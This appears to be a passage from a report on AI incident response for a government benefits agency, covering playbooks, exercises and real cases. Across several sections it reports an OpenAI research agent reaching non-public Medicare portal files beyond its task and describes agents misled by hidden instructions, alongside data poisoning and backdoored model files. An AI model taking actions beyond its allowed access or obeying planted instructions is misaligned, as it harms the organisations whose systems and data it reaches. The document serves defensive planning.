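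Containment may have to be much faster. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and failing agents could move faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. They also said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services, ExecutiveGov reports. An agency therefore needs to be able to cancel an agent's permissions everywhere at once.

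Recovery is the part of AI incident response that differs most from ordinary practice. Most of the work is over once a file server is running again, but after an agency puts a working classifier back in service, thousands of people may still be waiting for money because of the faulty one. The agency has to find those people, and the federal playbooks contain no steps for this.

### Incidents without an attacker

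*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from the same workshop, proposes dividing AI incidents into two categories. In an AI security incident, the system is the target. Their examples include data poisoning, prompt injection, stolen models and compromised suppliers. In an AI malfunction or misuse incident, the system is the source of harm, with or without a security breach. Examples include invented facts, operational failures, and criminals using a model to plan an attack.

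In-Q-Tel's research suggests that unintentional failures deserve at least as much preparation as attacks. In 2021, according to Brennen, it analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents dating back to 1988 and found that 95 per cent were unintentional, leaving about eight that involved an attacker.

That percentage is a poor estimate of today's risks. The incidents came from media reports, which are more likely to cover a visibly unfair decision than an unnoticed poisoning attack. The count also ends before public bodies began connecting language models to their documents, which made prompt injection a practical concern. But even if the share of incidents involving an attacker were now ten times higher, half would still have no attacker. A playbook only for attacks would also leave the example agency unprepared for the malfunction at the top of its threat table, which it considers the most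 harmful event.

The definition of harm also affects which incidents the playbook covers. Raunak and Cihon suggest that guidance on malfunctions could focus on national security and public safety, which might leave out a wrongly refused benefit. The agency uses Brennen's broader definition, which covers any unexpected or undesirable behaviour of an AI system that harms people or property, or could do so.

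Some incidents fit neither category. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, notes that an attacker may use AI to write better phishing emails or run a whole campaign. If the campaign steals files from an ordinary server, the ordinary playbook applies even though the attacker used AI.

Staff often can't tell at first which kind of incident they are facing. A sudden change in rankings could come from poisoned records or a new form. The agency's rule is to contain the problem first and classify it later, because the category seldom affects what staff do in the first 15 minutes. It does affect who leads the investigation and whom the agency must notify.

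### What every playbook needs

The agency writes its standing rules once and adds details for each kind of incident.

| Element | The agency's standing rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any listed sign opens the playbook, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Severity scale | Level 1 means about 10 claims affected; each further level means ten times as many, up to 100,000 at level 5 |
| Roles | One incident lead, with named deputies for technology, casework, law, privacy and communications |
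| Authority to switch off | The duty engineer can stop any AI system for four hours without approval |
| Manual fallback | Each system has a written alternative that staff try out twice a year |
| Evidence | Suspend deletion and copy the relevant records before repairing anything |
| Reporting | The lawyer on call keeps a list of deadlines and contacts |
| Notice to affected people | Anyone whose claim the agency delayed or wrongly decided receives a letter |
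| Conditions for restart | Someone who did not make the repair checks a written list |

Staff rate severity on the threat model's impact scale. They first set the level by the number of claims the system could have affected, then lower it as they learn more. An incident involving a suspect classifier that has ranked 120,000 claims starts at level 5, and drops to level 3 if only 1,800 of the rankings turn out to differ. The agency would rather alert the deputy director unnecessarily than find out on the third day that she should have been told.

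Deciding who can switch a system off is harder. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leaders may keep the authority to shut down critical services. That protects against a hasty decision, but it can delay the response if the leaders are asleep. A mistaken shutdown is also more disruptive for some systems than others. Replacing the classifier with last month's version causes little disruption, while a working day without the assistant's summaries adds about 830 hours of reading. A four-hour limit on shutting down the assistant keeps the extra reading from a mistake to at most half of that. Only the deputy director can extend the shutdown or end it early.

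### Deadlines in law

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance under FISMA | A US federal agency determines that a cybersecurity incident has occurred | Tell CISA within one hour |
| FISMA | The agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that the incident is major | Tell Congress within seven days |
| General Data Protection Regulation, in its EU and UK versions | The organisation learns of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours |
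| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system learns of a serious incident, which can be a malfunction | Tell the market surveillance authority within 15 days at most, and sooner in the gravest cases |

CISA's playbooks took the one-hour deadline from OMB's guidance for fiscal years 2019 and 2020. OMB has replaced that guidance several times, so the lawyer on call should check the current version. In July 2026, the newest annual guidance on the White House list of memoranda was OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025). In it, OMB warns that poor reporting can damage the investigation of sophisticated attacks, and tells agencies to coordinate their security and privacy staff when personal data is involved.

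The one-hour deadline starts only when the agency determines that there has been an incident. Determining that a classifier has been poisoned could take weeks if the agency insists on proof, so the example agency counts a reasonable suspicion as a determination, the same standard it sets for its supplier. As a result, it will sometimes send CISA a report that it later withdraws.

The two American deadlines apply only to cybersecurity incidents, so a classifier that fails without being attacked may trigger neither. Of the rules in the table, only the EU AI Act clearly covers such a failure, and it will matter for benefits systems once its high-risk duties apply to them. An American agency needs its own deadline for reporting malfunctions to its leaders, or staff may treat a serious malfunction as a routine software fault.

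### Playbook 1: poisoned retraining

A new classifier has been in full service for 12 days after finishing its trial. A fraud investigator notices that five false claims naming the same employer all ranked low. The data team runs the classifier on its fixed set of old claims and finds that claims naming that employer have moved from high to low, while most other rankings are unchanged.

1. **Switch, within 15 minutes.** The duty engineer puts last month's classifier back into service and stops the next training run. She doesn't wait for proof.
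2. **Preserve, within an hour.** She suspends deletion and copies the suspect weights, their training data, the signed training record and the claims database's change log to separate storage. Each person who handles a copy signs for it.
3. **Declare and report.** The head of security, who leads the response, decides that someone has probably altered the data. That decision starts the one-hour deadline for telling CISA. She tells the managers involved by phone because the intruder may be reading their email.
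4. **Trace the records, days 1 to 3.** Investigators find 60 false outcomes, entered through two caseworkers' accounts during the last three weeks before training. They block both accounts. The caseworkers may be victims, so nobody accuses them yet.
5. **Confirm the last trusted classifier.** All 60 outcomes are newer than last month's training data, so last month's classifier is sound. If one had been older, the agency would have had to go back another month and recheck that month's claims as well.
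6. **Rerun the claims, day 3.** The team runs the trusted classifier on every claim the bad one ranked, using the fields saved at the time.
7. **Review and correct, days 4 to 10.** Caseworkers examine every claim whose ranking changed, and the agency corrects wrong decisions.
8. **Retrain and restart.** The data team removes the false outcomes and builds a new classifier, which must meet the conditions below.

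The rerun keeps the human work manageable:

12 days × 10,000 claims = 120,000 claims

120,000 × 1.5 per cent = 1,800 changed rankings

Suppose the bad classifier had ranked 1,100 of these claims too low, so they didn't get a full review, and 700 too high, so they were delayed for a full review they didn't need. Each of the 1,100 now needs a full review, which takes 45 minutes. The 700 have already had one, so a caseworker needs only ten minutes to check each decision and work out the delay. The total is about 940 hours, or a week's work for 25 caseworkers. Fully reviewing all 120,000 claims would take 90,000 hours.

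The attacker may not have caused all 1,800 changes, because even two sound classifiers trained in different months rank some claims differently. If they normally differ on 1 per cent of claims, 1,200 of the rankings would have changed without an attack. The rerun can't show which changes the attack caused, so caseworkers review all 1,800.

The rerun can also miss harm. A well-written false claim may rank low under both classifiers, so investigators search the other 118,200 claims for the same employer, addresses and bank accounts. They also check the roughly 800 decisions made that month through the two accounts, because the 60 false outcomes were decisions on actual claims and some probably led to payments.

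During the review, the agency holds payment on any of the 1,100 claims it hasn't yet paid. Most of these claimants are probably honest, so the hold ends after five working days unless a caseworker has found a reason to extend it.

The agency sends the 700 people whose claims waited too long a letter explaining the delay, any money owed and how to complain. Anyone who received a wrong decision gets a new one, and the time limit for appeals starts again. The agency doesn't write to all 1,100, because a letter could warn the fraud ring and most honest claimants lost nothing. Breach law may not require any of these letters if nobody saw or took personal data, so the agency needs its own policy of sending them.

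The new classifier can enter service when:

- the claims division has signed the corrected training data
- the classifier has passed every release test, including a new one with claims that resemble the fraud ring's
- investigators know how someone got into the two accounts, or the deputy director has accepted in writing the risk of not knowing
- the head of the test team, who had no part in the repair, has checked the evidence for the other three.

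Last month's classifier will become less accurate as claims change, so the agency is under some pressure to finish. It schedules a review after 30 days but no automatic restart.

### Playbooks 2 to 4

| | 2. Compromised outside model | 3. Deceived or misbehaving agent | 4. Harmful error with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The text-reading model tries to contact an unknown computer | The drafting agent keeps requesting medical letters | A new form leaves some incomes blank, and seasonal workers rank high |
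| Trigger | Unexplained connection, failed hash check or publisher's warning | Three refused requests for medical letters in an hour, or an unauthorised promise in a draft | Drift alarm, or a jump in one group's complaints |
| First action | Cut the server off from the network but leave it running | Disable the agent's account and cancel its keys | Stop using the rankings for the affected claims |
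| Fallback | The second text reader, from an unrelated developer | Caseworkers write the letters | Oldest claims first, with a larger random sample for full review |
| Evidence | The server's memory and disk; the model files | Everything the agent read and tried to do | Both versions of the form; the fields the classifier received |
| Lead | Head of security | Head of security until the cause is clear | Deputy director for benefits |
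| Repair | Discard the model, rebuild the server, replace its keys and reread the letters | Correct any letters already sent; tighten the permission that failed | Correct the form and rerank the claims |
| Restart | A replacement passes the full intake process | The harmful action stays blocked when testers repeat the case | Two weekly comparisons with manual rankings stay within limits |

In the second playbook, the engineer leaves the server running because switching it off would erase its memory, which may contain the only copy of the attacker's program. CISA advises capturing images of both memory and disk. It also warns against sending suspicious files to public analysis services, since an attacker could learn of the investigation. The agency first treats the case as an ordinary intrusion because code hidden in the model file could steal letters, which is more urgent than a backdoor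 in the weights that could make the model misread them.

If the compromised model belongs to the assistant's supplier, the agency can't rebuild it. The agency switches off the summaries, demands the logs promised in the contract and waits for the supplier to fix the model. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. They also warn that the provider's privileged access makes a compromise of the provider more dangerous. They want contracts to specify which actions a provider can take on a customer's behalf, such as shutting down a service in an emergency.

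The third playbook starts by disabling the agent's account because stopping its program may not be enough. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that access tokens can remain valid after the program ends. Someone who has copied a token could keep using it. The caseworker's own account stays open, so she can continue working.

Investigators then review the material the agent had read. If they find a hidden instruction, this is an AI security incident, and the agency reports it to CISA and looks for similar documents. If they don't, the agent may have malfunctioned, and the supplier needs the record. A few clean reruns would prove little, so the agency restarts the agent only once the document store or letter system would block the harmful action if the agent attempted it again.

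Going back to last month's classifier would probably fail in the fourth playbook, because the form changed, not the model, and the older version would receive the same blank incomes. A team that had practised only the first playbook could lose a day discovering this. The security team should not lead the response, because the people who understand the form work in the benefits division. There is no attacker to tip off, so the agency can tell claimants about the error immediately.

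### Two AI-specific guides

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, published an AI cybersecurity playbook in January 2025. It deals mainly with voluntary information sharing, including what an organisation could tell CISA and its partners about an attack or vulnerability and what CISA may do with the information. Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an AI security incident from the playbook, so the definition is already influencing NIST's plans.

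NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, a continuing exchange for collective learning, from reporting, which is formal notice to an authority. The example agency could use the JCDC playbook to describe hidden instructions it has found so that other agencies can look for them. It would still have to report to CISA within the hour, and sharing wouldn't help a caseworker decide which claims to review.

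Japan's AI Safety Institute deals with the technical side of the response. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents a framework called the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), built around two tests. Observability is how well staff can see what the system did and why. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage. The example agency can use the tests to look for gaps in its playbooks:

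| | Staff can control it | Staff can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | The classifier: the agency can trace a score to its training data and change models | A supplier's agent whose actions appear in the agency's logs but which only the supplier can stop |
| **Staff can't observe it** | The assistant: the agency can switch it off but can't see why it left something out | A public chatbot that a caseworker uses without permission |

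Japan AISI warns that organisations that can control a system but not observe it tend to overreact. If summaries of handwritten letters start to contain errors and the agency can't tell which documents are affected, it has to switch off every summary. With the records described in the monitoring section, it could withhold only the summaries of handwritten letters. The agency also adds a separate switch for each type of document, because knowing which summaries are faulty is of little use if it can only turn them all off at once.

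This preference for the smallest possible shutdown conflicts with CISA's advice that containment should cover all of the attacker's related activity. A broad shutdown delays payments, but a narrow one may leave an intruder inside. It is reasonable to choose based on how disruptive the fallback would be. The agency withdraws the whole classifier at once because last month's version is ready to replace it. For the assistant, it tries a partial shutdown first unless there are signs that documents are leaving the network.

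The AI-IRS is still a concept, and no published trial has tested it. The evidence for it is three imagined scenarios, each described once with good controls and once without. In one, a company retrains a model on mislabelled data. With good controls, an AI system finds the bad data, isolates the affected components and restores the model before any person intervenes.

A benefits agency should be cautious about letting software remove training records by itself, because an attacker who can make honest outcomes look suspicious can get them deleted. The agency lets software recommend records for removal but requires a person to approve the change. It adopts another of Japan AISI's suggestions, a separate control channel with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system behaves abnormally. For the drafting agent, this channel is the identity system, which the agent can't reach.

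### The revision NIST has planned

Japan AISI says that the third revision of SP 800-61 was not written with AI's changing behaviour in mind, and NIST apparently agrees that the guidance needs more work. In November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, IR 8621 warns that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

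NIST plans to update SP 800-61 with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. It is also considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If In-Q-Tel's count is roughly right, Part B, which NIST may not write, would cover the more common kind of incident. At the workshop, Nelson was still asking which example incidents would justify new guidance, so the contents are largely undecided.

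Some of the workshop's recommendations don't depend on the revision. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights and commitments to provide evidence, because suppliers and resellers may hold the records investigators need. The example agency already has most of these terms. It also adds the supplier's emergency phone number to each playbook and calls it once a quarter to check that someone answers, because it may need information from the supplier at night.

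### The October practices and the organisations they leave out

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026 address a narrower problem, the "SI control incident", which they define as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are meant mainly for developers but can also apply to organisations that deploy agents on long tasks with little supervision, according to National Law Review.

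The example agency's drafting agent handles one letter at a time, so the practices fit it only loosely. The agency can use the five stages as a checklist for malfunctions, but hidden instructions fall outside the definition, so the agency needs its own playbook for them.

In a TechRadar opinion article, the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga objects that the practices neglect outside organisations affected by an incident. He argues that many of the recent incidents reached parties who weren't training or evaluating an agent (the next section describes some of them). Such an organisation may hear about the incident only when the laboratory tells it, and may have deleted its logs by then. Mitiga sells incident response, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more help.

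He is right about the intended audience, but guidance for laboratories doesn't also have to serve their victims. If an outside agent enters an agency's portal, the agency can still use SP 800-61 and the federal playbooks, and he agrees that the victim should treat the event as an intrusion. His point about late notice is stronger, because an organisation that keeps logs for 90 days could lose the evidence before it knew to look. The example agency keeps its event log for a year, which would cover a delay of several months.

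The federal playbooks have a gap for unintended intrusions by AI agents. If a laboratory's agent breaks into the agency's portal during a test without anyone intending it, a literal reader could say that CISA's incident playbook doesn't apply because the intrusion resulted from "unintentional behavior only". FISMA defines an incident by whether someone had lawful authority, not by intent, so the agency would still have an incident to report. The agency's own intrusion playbook therefore starts with any unauthorised access and leaves the question of intent to the investigators.

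## Exercises and real incidents

The example agency has four playbooks that nobody has used. The first requires the duty engineer to put last month's classifier back into service within 15 minutes, and the agency won't know whether she can do that until she tries. It can test a playbook by talking through an imagined incident, by carrying out the steps, and by reviewing afterwards what people did.

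### What each kind of exercise can reveal

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an incident in stages and the people who would handle it say what they would do. Nobody touches a live system, so a tabletop is cheap and safe. It is useful for exposing confusion about who decides what. The example agency spends 90 minutes on the poisoned classifier. Everyone agrees to withdraw it, but three managers each assume that another will tell caseworkers to distrust the past 12 days' rankings. The playbook names nobody for this task, so the agency assigns it to the deputy for casework.

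A technical drill tests the real system or a copy of it, so it can reveal problems that a tabletop exercise misses because participants describe the system they believe they have. Suppose that in an evening drill, the duty engineer takes 50 minutes to switch back to last month's classifier. The old weights had gone back to the encrypted store after the new classifier's trial, two people have to approve any copy, and the second approver was on a train. The agency keeps the approval rule but now leaves last month's weights loaded on a standby server, so the switch needs no copying and takes six minutes in the next drill.

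A drill can also test detection. The data team could add 60 false outcomes to a copy of the training data without telling the analysts who check it, then time how long the analysts take to notice. Drills on live services need more care because they can delay payments, so the agency switches off the assistant's summaries for only 20 caseworkers for one morning.

Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain, so one successful drill is weak evidence that a step is reliable. Even if the agency rehearses a step twice a year for five years and all ten drills succeed, the formula that the test team uses for clean trials gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 26 per cent.

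An after-action review follows an exercise or a real incident. It usually starts with a "hot wash", a short discussion while memories are fresh, and ends with a written report. The review can show why people departed from the playbook, which response times alone can't, but only if they can admit mistakes without punishment. Each fix needs an owner and a due date, and the next drill should begin with the step that failed last time.

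### The exercises of 2024

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024, at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA reported that its JCDC partnership ran the four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice. CyberScoop (2024) reported that the cyber authorities of Australia, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Canada observed. Participants worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it.

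The second exercise took place later that year at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models. Scale AI counted more than 90 participants, including some from the financial sector. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that this exercise tested a draft of the JCDC playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA offers the first scenario for download so other organisations can run it.

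It is hard to tell how much the exercises improved the playbook. CISA had planned to publish an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024, and published the "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook" in January 2025. In its announcement, CISA credited about 150 specialists with shaping it and promised regular updates, but did not identify any passage that changed because of an exercise. The praise in both of CISA's announcements comes mostly from participating companies, several of which sell AI security products.

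Like the playbook, the exercises dealt with sharing information, not with whether a benefits office could keep paying claims.

In-Q-Tel's role-play is closer to that problem because its scenario has no attacker. Brennen describes a 60-minute session in which players learn that a data scientist has found bias in a deepfake detector. Officials are relying on the detector to judge whether a video is genuine, and a mistake could have grave geopolitical consequences. The players must decide what to do with a tool that is still running but that they no longer fully trust.

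Brennen also lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should cover. Some would make good tabletop questions, such as how staff reproduce and verify a reported failure, and when to keep watching a suspicious system and when to intervene. The example agency's managers disagree about when to intervene, and it is better for them to argue about it in an exercise than during an incident. The fraud investigator wants to leave the poisoned classifier running for a day to identify the ring, while the deputy director wants it out of service immediately.

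### CISA's leaked credentials

In 2026 CISA had to respond to an incident of its own after a contractor copied some of the agency's code for building cloud systems, including working passwords and keys, to a public repository on a personal GitHub account. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the repository stayed public for almost six months and held 844 megabytes of data, including administrator credentials for three servers in Amazon's government cloud and plaintext passwords for dozens of internal systems.

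A researcher at GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed passwords, found the repository on 14 May. He emailed the contractor, tried CISA's platform for reporting vulnerabilities, and finally contacted the journalist who runs KrebsOnSecurity. CISA heard from the journalist on 15 May and took the repository offline. It then shut down its development environment and revoked the contractor's access, but needed more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other credentials.

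CISA published its own review on 9 July, after a senator had asked for a classified briefing, as MeriTalk reported. The review shows which parts of the response CISA had prepared and which it had not:

| What the response needed | What CISA had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A company's automatic alerts, sent to the account that exposed the data | Adequate monitoring of its own for exposed passwords |
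| A way for outsiders to report a leak | A platform for vulnerabilities that affect the wider community | A clear channel for problems at CISA itself |
| Written steps | A general incident playbook | A playbook for GitHub and cloud exposure |
| Fast replacement of keys | Staff who could replace them | A well-tested process across connected systems |
| Evidence of misuse | Logs that showed where the keys had been used | Some further logs, which CISA has since added |

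When the incident in the third row began, CISA had a general playbook but none for this kind of exposure, so staff spent the early part of the incident writing one. CISA has also published playbooks for other federal agencies since 2021. The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks* mistakenly reported that CISA had no prepared plan for any cybersecurity incident.

CISA's security team may never have seen the nine automated warnings that Guillaume Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher, said CISA had ignored before 15 May. KrebsOnSecurity explains that GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account that exposed the data, which in this case belonged to the contractor. A better playbook would not have helped with that, but scanning public code for CISA's own passwords might have.

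This incident was a failure of CISA's development environment and involved no AI model, but the example agency's build system holds the same kinds of keys (see the section on protecting the development environment). GitGuardian recommends a separate playbook for leaked credentials that specifies who revokes the keys, who contacts GitHub, and who checks the repository's history as well as its current files.

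The agency turns this into a drill by picking one of the contractor's administrators and replacing every key that person could have copied. Suppose there are 60 keys, each takes 20 minutes to replace, and two engineers share the work. They should finish in ten hours. In the drill they replace 57 on the first day, but the last three connect to a partner agency whose only contact is away until Monday. CISA blamed its own delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections with federal and industry partners, so a drill that covers only an agency's own servers would miss the slowest part of the work.

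CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments, and that no customer or mission data was exposed. It also replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, not only those in the repository. That takes longer, but it doesn't depend on knowing what the contractor copied.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*. It was looking for published statistics but got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia.

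The minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
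| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to validate the report and warn other executives | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

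It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, so counting from the American date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days instead of 83.

Most of the delay was outside the government's control. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the incident in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and another 29 to report it. The government took nine days to tell its own central offices. A perfect playbook at Services Australia could have saved at most those nine days. Better monitoring of the portal could have saved far more, because Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the breach might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

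The nine days still matter. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and staff then checked whether the vulnerability was real. That was a sensible way to handle a stranger's report of a possible flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting an incident, because its own model had already read internal files and written a small test file to the server.

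Services Australia needed a rule that any report of actual access goes straight to the incident lead, and a list of the central offices to call. It also needed an agreed plan for announcing the breach, because government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. A notification clause like the one in the example agency's contract would not have solved the problem, because it binds a supplier in its dealings with a customer, and this agent accessed Services Australia's systems uninvited.

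If the portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.

OpenAI admitted at the October hearing that its initial responses "fell short". In a longer apology, the company said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It also disclosed that its models had interacted with other Australian services, including a crime-mapping tool and a bushfire history service in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. According to OpenAI's own review, the Medicare agent did not access patient records or personal information. The incident led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by agencies, and has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Mandatory reporting of such incidents was also under consideration at the time of the hearing.

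The example agency tests its own inbox. At 5pm on a Friday, a colleague from another department emails it a report of access to the claims portal, written in the same mild language, and the security team times how long the message takes to reach the incident lead. It reaches the lead at 10.40am on Monday. The agency starts checking the inbox at weekends and adds a phone number to its reporting page.

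### A response plan nobody had tried

In September 2025 CISA published an advisory about a breach at a large, unnamed civilian federal agency. The advisory is a clear official account of what happens when an agency has a response plan but doesn't practise it, though the breach did not involve AI.

Attackers entered through a public-facing mapping server on 11 July 2024, 11 days after a critical flaw in its software was disclosed. On 15 July a security tool on that server detected one of their programs, but nobody at the agency noticed the alert. The attackers entered a second mapping server through the same flaw on 24 July. The agency discovered the intrusion on 31 July, when another alert came from a database server, and contained it before asking CISA for help.

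The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. The agency could not give CISA's investigators remote access to the system that held its logs, so at first they could not review everything they needed. They also had to wait for the agency's change control board to approve their monitoring software before installing it. CISA concluded that the agency could have found these obstacles in advance by testing the plan, for example in a tabletop exercise, but had not tested it for a long time.

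That conclusion is reasonable for the access problems, because asking in a tabletop exercise who will give CISA a login tonight would show that nobody knows. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole breach. A tabletop would probably not have revealed that one web server lacked the security tool, or that staff weren't watching the alerts. The agency could have found those gaps by putting a harmless test file on each public server and seeing who responded. Such a drill in early July might have led staff to catch the intrusion 16 days sooner, before the attackers reached the second mapping server.

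The attackers entered the second server before the federal deadline for patching the flaw had passed, so an agency can meet every deadline and still patch too late to prevent a breach.

The example agency prepares accounts for CISA's investigators and keeps the accounts disabled until an incident lead activates them. Its change board also approves the emergency installation of CISA's software in advance. Both took an afternoon to arrange and will need testing because software and staff change.

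### A failure without an attacker

Michigan's unemployment agency harmed far more people than any of these breaches is known to have harmed, and no attacker was involved. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used its MiDAS system to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without human review. The system compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated discrepancies as signs of fraud. It also sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped using, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit.

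MiDAS followed programmed rules instead of learning from data, so it was not machine learning, although it would probably fit the broad US statutory definition of AI. The example agency's fourth playbook covers similar errors.

The state later reviewed the findings. Of the 40,195 that the system made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of another 22,589 made with some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. Together that is about 44,000 false findings. The error rate in the second group shows that human involvement was a poor safeguard. That rate was lower than the first group's, but this doesn't prove that human review halved the errors, because the cases may have been different to begin with.

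Michigan stopped the fully automated findings, reversed the wrong ones and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, seven years after the automated findings stopped, it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. By then, people had lost wages and tax refunds to the state's debt collection, and some had gone bankrupt.

With an error rate of 85 per cent, a competent reviewer who checked three findings at random would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of spotting at least one mistake. The system needed regular sampling, a set number of errors that would trigger a shutdown, and an official with the authority to order it. The example agency's playbooks include all three, and its tabletop exercise tests whether that official would use her authority with a backlog of 10,000 claims a day.

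### How far these cases can be trusted

None of these four failures was an attack on a government's machine learning model. The most specialised parts of a playbook, such as rerunning claims after someone has poisoned a classifier, are still based on reasoning rather than experience.

The organisations involved also wrote much of the record. CISA called its own response to the leak "swift", but a journalist reported that important keys stayed valid for more than 48 hours. OpenAI investigated its own agent. The Medicare emails are better evidence of the government's response because officials wrote them at the time, without knowing that a senator would ask for them. CISA was an outside investigator for the 2025 advisory, though it had an interest in explaining why its own work had been slow.

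Four published cases can't show how common such failures are, because an agency that never detects a breach has nothing to publish, and one that handles a breach well may see no reason to. The cases also can't show that exercises reduce harm, because nobody has compared similar agencies that did and didn't rehearse. CISA's view that a tabletop exercise would have exposed the access problems is plausible but untested.

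A single case can still show that a capable organisation may have a particular gap. The national cyber defence agency lacked a playbook for leaked cloud keys, so the example agency should check whether it has one, which takes a few minutes. In two of the cases, an outsider's warning went to a channel meant for something else. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but sending a test email to check where such a warning would go takes little effort.

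The agency can also collect better evidence by recording, for every drill and real incident, when the problem began, when someone noticed it, when staff contained it and when the affected people were told. If several agencies published these times, including for incidents they handled badly, researchers could compare agencies that rehearse with those that don't.
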